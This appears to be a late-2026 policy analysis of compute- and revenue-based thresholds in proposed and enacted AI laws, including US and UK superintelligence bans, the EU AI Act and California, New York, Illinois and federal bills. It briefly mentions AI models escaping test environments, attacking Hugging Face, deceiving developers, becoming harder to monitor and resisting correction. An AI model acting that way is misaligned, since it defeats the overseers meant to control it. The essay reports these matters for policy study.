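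The shop's chatbot should be legal under the British rules on manipulation, which concern only persuading people to do seriously harmful things. Under the American rule, its legality depends on how a court would read "deceive". Even a small model can write a convincing falsehood, so if that were enough, the rule would cover most language models. If the rule applies only to a system that misleads people in pursuit of its own goals, the chatbot would be legal.

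The shop might also build its chatbot on Astra instead of a small model. Customers would ask the same questions about sofas and get much the same answers, but the system would have a banned ability. Restricting what the chatbot is used for might not make it legal, because the American rule depends on what a system can do.

### The evidence that AI accelerates AI research

The American precursor with the most detailed evidence is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. METR examined this ability at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

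METR's report of 5 November concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the speedup was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, which didn't include the newest unreleased models.

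METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. A simple calculation shows what this implies for the wording of the bill:

1. Set the old pace at 1 and the new pace at 2, so the acceleration is 1.
2. AI accounts for 80% of it, or 0.8.
3. Without the added contribution from AI, the pace would have been 1.2.
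4. The added AI help therefore makes progress 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7 times, as fast.

With the same 80% share, the low and high ends of METR's range give speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.1 times. A court might call 1.2 a modest acceleration and 2.1 a great one, and the evidence is consistent with either.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, where users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's pace. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times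 as fast.

The benchmark measure may exaggerate progress on messier work because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. METR also warned against underestimating progress, since automating more research tasks could speed it up further. It saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

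Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of what METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, and acknowledged that leaving them out made METR's work harder to verify. His safety worry is reasonable, but leaving out the causes also protects a commercial secret.

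Anthropic measures automation more directly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports the company's figure that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic noted in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that it had used its own models to make the ratings. AI's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, since it may be taking over the easier parts first. METR found that AI contributed to research progress at the company mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

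Either figure would also be hard to use in enforcing the bill, because the American precursor is a capacity of a particular system, while METR measured the progress of a whole company with several internal models, expert staff and a lot of compute. The same model might greatly accelerate research at Anthropic but hardly change it at a university with 16 chips. Still, the evidence makes it hard to treat this precursor as a distant possibility. In a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

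### Whether the bills leave ordinary AI legal

Schlangen argued in Reason that the American bill would outlaw systems already in use. He cited the sponsors' press release, which described existing models as able to hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list of precursors. He acknowledged that people might dispute whether METR's doubling amounts to a great acceleration, but pointed out that the word "automate" has no such qualification.

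The sponsors could reply that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it. On that reading, no model known in 2026 qualifies, because people still direct the work. But then the rule would take effect only after someone had built a system that could do AI research alone, which the rule is supposed to prevent. If automating any part of the process is enough, the rule covers far more than frontier models, because researchers have long used ordinary software to choose the settings for a training run. The bill needs a threshold between these two readings, such as a share of the work or a level of human control.

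Schlangen also objected that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training, as OpenAI did with Astra. Recklessness normally requires someone to ignore a serious risk, so a careful developer who is surprised by a model should be safe from that charge. But after the events of 2026, a developer training a much stronger model could hardly claim that its hacking ability was unforeseeable.

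Supporters of both bills say that useful AI would remain. Casar said that his bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs. Sobel told Parliament that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", and that superintelligence was different because it wouldn't be a tool. Their claim is convincing for spam filters, satellite navigation and most small chatbots.

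Medical research is a harder case. MegaSyn, the drug-design tool that also proposed toxic molecules, could help design chemical weapons, an ability that counts as a precursor under the American bill. ControlAI's British draft handles this case better, because its definition requires independence and MegaSyn needs people to direct it.

ControlAI's draft could also affect ordinary business. One precursor skill is independently obtaining enough money to buy services or hire staff. A company might train an agent to run an online shop, keep the accounts and pay suppliers on its own. If the training made the agent better at earning money, it could count as deliberately improving a precursor skill. The draft requires the burden of its precautions to be proportionate to the risk, but that protection doesn't cover the separate offence of facilitating superintelligence.

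Both bills could also restrict research into technical ways to make AI safer. In Anthropic's experiment on automated alignment research, AI systems chose the training methods and an automated monitor approved their code. Under ControlAI's draft, an AI carries out research with material autonomy if it helps to determine the methods and no person approves them before each important stage. A British laboratory that repeated the experiment could therefore commit an offence carrying a life sentence, even though the purpose was safety. The draft also applies to government bodies, including the AI Security Institute.

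Supporters have a reason to accept this, because an AI that can improve alignment methods can probably improve other training methods too, and an exemption for safety research would invite every developer to call its work safety research. But the bills would also rule out the plan that OpenAI's Superalignment team had relied on, and researchers would have to find the technical means largely without help from AI.

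The sponsors' case would be more persuasive if they described the American bill as a ban on superintelligence and on some existing frontier models. Casar came close to doing so in the September press release, when he said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people. Someone who thinks those models are already too dangerous will see covering them as a strength, but the bill doesn't provide the exemption for less capable systems that OpenAI proposed in 2023.

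### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

On 6 November, the day after METR published its report, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even win Republican support.

A law of this kind would leave most precursors alone and concentrate on the activity that could bring superintelligence fastest. Casar said recursive self-improvement shouldn't go ahead unabated "until we have better control on the situation", a condition that his permanent ban on superintelligence doesn't include. The narrower proposal is closer to the position of OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who had written in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it was safe. Neither Casar nor Lehane explained who would decide that the condition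 had been met.

Asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to his broader bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. If the ban borrowed the bill's precursor about automating or accelerating research, the dispute over existing models would return. A ban limited to fully autonomous self-improvement would avoid that dispute, but it would not cover the AI assistance that METR found was behind most of Anthropic's progress.

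ControlAI's test of material autonomy lies between these two options. It lets AI do much of the work if a person specifies or approves the goals and methods before each important stage. This gives an inspector records to examine, but the approval could become a formality. If an AI proposes 200 experiments a day and a researcher spends eight hours reviewing them, each experiment gets less than two and a half minutes. The draft's definition of the precursor skills disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement. The draft has no such wording for automated research, but a narrower law could add it.

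Enforcing a ban would also require access inside companies. Compute records wouldn't have revealed the change at Anthropic, because growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR spent 11 weeks there by invitation, and its estimate of the new pace still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. Inspectors would need similar access to every leading developer, including unwilling ones. They would also need a rule for deciding which end of such a range to act on.

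## The EU AI Act and its 10^25 FLOP line

The bans proposed in Washington and London would need inspectors with access to AI companies. The European Union's AI Act already gives officials some of that access. It divides general-purpose AI models into two groups, mainly by whether their training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and gives developers of the more capable group extra duties rather than banning their models.

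### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products. That is hard to test, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

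The figure of 10^23 FLOP is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large body of data. By a common rule of thumb, training uses six FLOP per parameter per token, so such a model would reach 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 on the same data. The Commission first proposed a different figure, based partly on research models from universities and non-profits, but decided that these models weren't typical of what the Act should cover.

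A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion but isn't general-purpose. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. Chess programs and weather models aren't general-purpose, regardless of their compute. A drug-design tool like MegaSyn probably wouldn't be either, however toxic the molecules it proposed, so the Commission couldn't move it into the stricter group, which includes only general-purpose models.

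The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

The Act classifies the models that face its stricter rules as models "with systemic risk". Their developers must address dangers including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

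A model belongs to the group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law, shows how compute comes in: the law presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to go through a procedure set out in Article 52 and the guidelines:

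1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates the total compute.
2. If the total will pass 10^25 FLOP, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. It reports the figure to two significant digits and explains how it arrived at it.
3. The developer may argue in the same notification that the model doesn't pose systemic risks.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument and gives reasons. Until it accepts, the developer has all the duties of the stricter group.

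To rebut the presumption, the developer must show that its model isn't among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. Safeguards against misuse don't count towards the rebuttal, however good they are, and only help the developer meet its duties once the model is classified as having systemic risk. If the facts behind a successful rebuttal change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again.

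The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The first criteria for designation in Annex XIII are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The European Commission also mentions tests of capability, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation.

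Designation could correct some of the mistakes that result from using a compute threshold. But the Commission has to notice the model first, and developers of models below 10^25 FLOP have no duty to report them.

### Two models on either side of the line

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 1.1 × 10^25 for Huawei's Pangu Ultra. If two new models with these totals came onto the EU market in autumn 2026, both under a free and open-source licence, the larger one would have cost about $3.5 million more to train in rented chips. This figure uses Clark's assumptions and November's median reserved price.

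| Duty | Model at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | No | Yes, possibly before training starts |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No, because it is open-source | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No, because it is open-source | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
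| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from intruders | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models from only the two documentation duties, and models with systemic risk lose that exemption. If the smaller model were closed, its developer would have to meet those two duties as well. The developer also has to track the model's total training compute, because the guidelines treat everything the same developer does after pre-training as part of one model. Another 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of the developer's own fine-tuning would take the model over the line.

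The last four duties in the table come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The developer of the larger model can show that it meets them by following an approved code of practice, or by some other means that the Commission assesses. Some of these duties achieve much less once an open model is released. For instance, protecting the weights from theft makes sense only until anyone can download them.

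The 10^25 FLOP line resembles the exemption OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023, since the risk controls apply only above it. But the Act also sets rules for weaker systems. Some of its rules depend on what a system is used for, so a chatbot has to identify itself as a machine whether its model was trained with 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP. The rules for high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

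A company that adapts someone else's model usually doesn't take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that places a model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this transfer of duties happens only in exceptional cases. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, it happens if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the larger of the two models, that is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $4 million of rented chips. Hardly any business that fine-tunes a model for its own customers will spend that much.

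The test works well for such businesses but is less good at identifying dangerous modifications. Improvements after pre-training can take little compute, so a company could make a model much more capable while staying far below the one-third threshold. Someone who fine-tuned an open model to remove its safeguards would need even less.

### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It names another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number in autumn 2026 was almost certainly higher.

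Secondary reports of Epoch's data put the number of models at 12 in April 2026 and more than 30 in May. New releases can't explain the jump, since all 33 models had been announced by mid-2025. The 33 models come from 12 developers, so the April figure may be a count of developers mistaken for a count of models.

Epoch's list also differs from what the Commission would count. It includes Inflection-2, whose developer reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, although the Act's presumption applies only above that number. It also includes a model that was still in training, and it covers models whether or not their developers offer them in the EU. Like the Commission's guidelines, it doesn't treat every fine-tuned version as a new model.

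Many of the estimates are rough because developers often don't publish their totals. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. It infers some of the others from benchmark scores, a method it tested on models whose compute it knew. Those test estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the true figure, which was below the line. An official who had only the scores would have demanded a notification that the developer didn't owe.

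The Commission should know more than Epoch, since developers have to notify it. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### Pressure to change the number

By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the number dated from 2023, that tens of models were expected to pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to a change. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law, and has said it could move the threshold or add others. The official text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the Act, still set the figure at 10^25.

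Raising the line to 10^26 would make the group much smaller. Epoch gives a numerical estimate for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of those, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above 10^26. The 23 that would lose the presumption include the original GPT-4, which no longer matches the most advanced models. The reduction might be temporary, though, because Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027.

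If the threshold stays at 10^25, developers of older or weaker models can still use the rebuttal. Under the guidelines, the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold and whether it is still among the most advanced. But the Act describes rebuttal as exceptional. If dozens of developers had good grounds for one, the Commission would have to examine each case separately, which a higher threshold would avoid.

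A deeper problem is that the Commission says "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level, so the standard rises as the best models improve. A model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills might not count as one of the most advanced in 2029, but it would be just as good at breaking into a hospital's network. The Commission could try to designate it because of its impact, for example if it had many users, but a model that only a few criminals use wouldn't meet that test. Under a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, large models of this kind would at least still be presumed to pose systemic risks.

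### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

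The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more accurate, because his firm represents model developers in their dealings with the office.

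Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the office. It concerned duties that apply both above and below the 10^25 FLOP line, so the first wave of enforcement reached well beyond the makers of the largest models.

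After the summer's escapes and break-ins, the Commission said in mid-September that it was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which draws on an article by the German technology site Heise. A spokesman said it was high time that developers got these models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

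By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relayed a report that the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, which matters because chain-of-thought monitoring is OpenAI's main check on alignment.

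Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, thought this was too little. In an open letter, they urged the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders, to ensure full enforcement. According to Uuk's summary, they wanted the EU to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify compute totals and test results. Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, itself a campaign group, but Epoch's difficulty in estimating compute from outside shows that relying on developers' declarations is a real weakness.

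### Training without proof of safety

The Act doesn't require developers to prove that a model is safe before they train it. A developer can notify the Commission under Article 52 before a run starts, but the Commission then decides only whether the model belongs in the stricter group, not whether training may begin. Article 55 requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not to get official approval of a safety case before continuing. A developer could therefore notify the Commission that it was about to train a superintelligence, admit that nobody knew how to control it, and begin the run without waiting for a reply.

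The developer would still have duties during the training run. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins when pre-training starts, and the developer must keep assessing and reducing risks from then on. If it failed, the Commission could demand corrective measures and impose a fine. These powers could influence a careful company with a large European business, but they are poorly suited to a system that could prevent people from correcting it. A fine comes after the failure, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded.

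The Act also has a gap for models that never reach customers. Its definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Under the Commission's FAQ, the duties still apply to models a company uses internally if that use is essential to a product or service it provides to others. It is debatable whether this covers a model that a company uses only to design its next one.

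## American laws that bind only large developers

American legislators have mostly combined a compute threshold with a test of the developer's size or spending, so that the heaviest duties fall on a few rich companies. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, by contrast, applies to a laboratory of 20 people as much as to Google.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covers a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices, or if someone made it by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The $10 million condition would hardly ever have excluded a model that met the compute threshold. On Clark's assumptions, that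 much fine-tuning takes 10.4 million chip-hours, which cost less than $10 million only if an H100 rents for under 96 cents an hour.

A developer would have had duties at three points:

- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol.
- Before using or releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and take reasonable care over safeguards.
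- Each year from 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such harm. No later state law has a rule this close to the claim that safety must come first, but the bill would still have let developers train a model before anyone knew whether it was safe.

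Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Changing the threshold for which models the law covers can't answer both objections.

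Newsom's first complaint was fair, and the bill's process for updating its thresholds would not have fixed the problem. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million cost condition would have stayed, apart from adjustments for inflation. At the median reserved price of November 2026, $100 million buys about 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^23 FLOP to cover a small biology model, the bill would still have exempted the model because training it cost less than $100 million.

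Newsom wanted regulation to be based on evidence about a system's actual risks and on where people use it. He offered no test that could replace the thresholds, but he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### What SB 53 kept and changed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the condition on training cost and instead divides developers by revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

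| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
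| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic facts include the release date, the languages a model supports and its intended uses, which most developers would publish anyway. The safety framework is a bigger commitment, because a large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. But the company still writes the framework itself, and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

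SB 53 does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk or require outside audits. An earlier version would have required audits starting in 2030, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The penalty is also small, since a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

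The legislature's findings, in AGORA's copy, acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new laws may then be necessary. For now, the legislature wanted to avoid burdening those companies. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore applies to SB 53 as well. Because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, a developer it covers needlessly bears a much lighter burden than it would have under SB 1047, but a dangerous model that the law misses is just as dangerous.

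From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations favour measures such as compute and revenue over tests of capability.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law closely follows California's and uses the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

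That amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. An earlier text from the New York State Senate covered anyone who had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, if at least one of them had cost over $5 million. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors, spent $300 million of it on training runs and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the earlier text, but would have only the lighter duties under the amended law.

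New York goes further than California in two respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the administrative costs. This is close to a vehicle registration, because the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts but contains no evidence of safety. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, on top of the costs it owes.

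Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026, again with the same thresholds. It requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 2027 and to publish a safety framework from 2028. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such audits.

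The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including passages the developer has redacted from public versions. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its own promises, but it checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the model is safe. A developer that faithfully applies a framework with a high threshold for dangerous cyber skills can pass with a model it would have had to hold back under a stricter framework.

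### The proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require anyone who trained a system using more than 10^26 operations, whatever the size of their company, to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing it.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would bind frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its duties closely follow those in the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but fines could reach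 $1 million a day.

The two then turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. They introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party.

| Proposal | Developers with the main duties | Main duties | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any that train past 10^26 FLOP | Federal testing before release | Leaves it in place |
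| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Past 10^26 FLOP, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Safety framework, annual audit | Bars new state duties on catastrophic risk |
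| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Past 10^26 FLOP, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | The same, plus an assessment of whether the safeguards are adequate | Bars new state duties on catastrophic risk |

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would apply to developers with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has to meet the compute, revenue and spending tests together, and each added test can only shrink the group covered. Anthropic's bill requires meeting only one of its two tests, so it would cover a laboratory that spends billions on research and sells nothing, as well as a company that earns a lot from AI but spends less on research. Its revenue test counts only AI revenue, so a supermarket chain's food sales would not make it a large AI developer.

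For very large developers, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would go beyond an Illinois-style audit. A federally licensed organisation would judge whether a company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the safeguards would be acceptable. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of such a disaster, especially if the benefits went mainly to the company's customers and the damage to everyone else.

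The bill also defines reportable incidents more broadly than the states do. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, referred to an advanced AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment. Under the three state laws, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a state would have to rely on another category, such as a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act does not require an injury, which would make such escapes much easier to classify as reportable incidents.

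A serious flaw in the FRONTIER Act is that the responsible official may raise the thresholds but not lower them. The U.S. House of Representatives' text tells the official to choose levels that include the developers who present catastrophic risk, considering improvements in training methods. But those improvements let developers build the same model with less compute, which would call for a lower compute threshold. If a dangerous model eventually takes just 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

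### The dispute over state laws

The largest dispute about the June draft was over its effect on state laws. It would override those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, ArcaMax reported, but states could still regulate how people use AI. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, supported the federal safety rules and called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping override of state law would make it harmful on balance (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

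The state rules differ little so far. They use the same compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definitions, and Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law that includes audits. Developers still have a reasonable complaint about separate rules, since they may have to report the same incident to three agencies under two deadlines. The override would save them some paperwork now, but it would mainly stop states from adopting stricter rules later, such as the release ban in SB 1047.

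The FRONTIER Act's override of state law is narrower. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes it as a ban on "new substantive obligations" for AI developers concerning catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *HR9925*, says the ban covers transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still enforce general laws and protect minors. If "new" refers to laws passed after the federal one, California's existing duties would remain in force. That would fit poorly with the aim of another sponsor, Scott Peters, who wanted uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork".

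None of these federal proposals had become law by the end of November 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later step. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced in the Congress that begins in January 2027. For now, the state laws are the only binding American rules of this kind.

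### Three developers under the laws

Suppose a start-up trains a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It had $40 million in revenue last year and has spent $400 million on AI over three years. At November's median reserved price, the run would cost about $136 million, so all of SB 1047's duties would have applied. Under the three state laws, the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish basic facts about its model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements. In California and Illinois it must also protect employees who report dangers. It needs no framework or audit, and the states' civil penalties don't apply, although a Californian employee could sue it for retaliation. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't require a framework or audit either, because the start-up has spent less than $1 billion.

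If a technology company with $20 billion in revenue bought control of the start-up, the state laws would count that revenue too, and the start-up would face all the heavier duties for the same model. Growth would trigger those duties more slowly. If the start-up's sales passed $500 million in March 2027, it would not become a large developer until January 2028, because the state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act would apply its revenue and spending tests every month.

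A university that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP has none of these duties, even if the original developer used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. California and New York count only the compute that a developer has used itself, and Illinois' less explicit definition is most naturally read the same way. This way of counting protects ordinary research, and it would equally protect someone outside a university who spent $11,000 on removing an open model's safeguards. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

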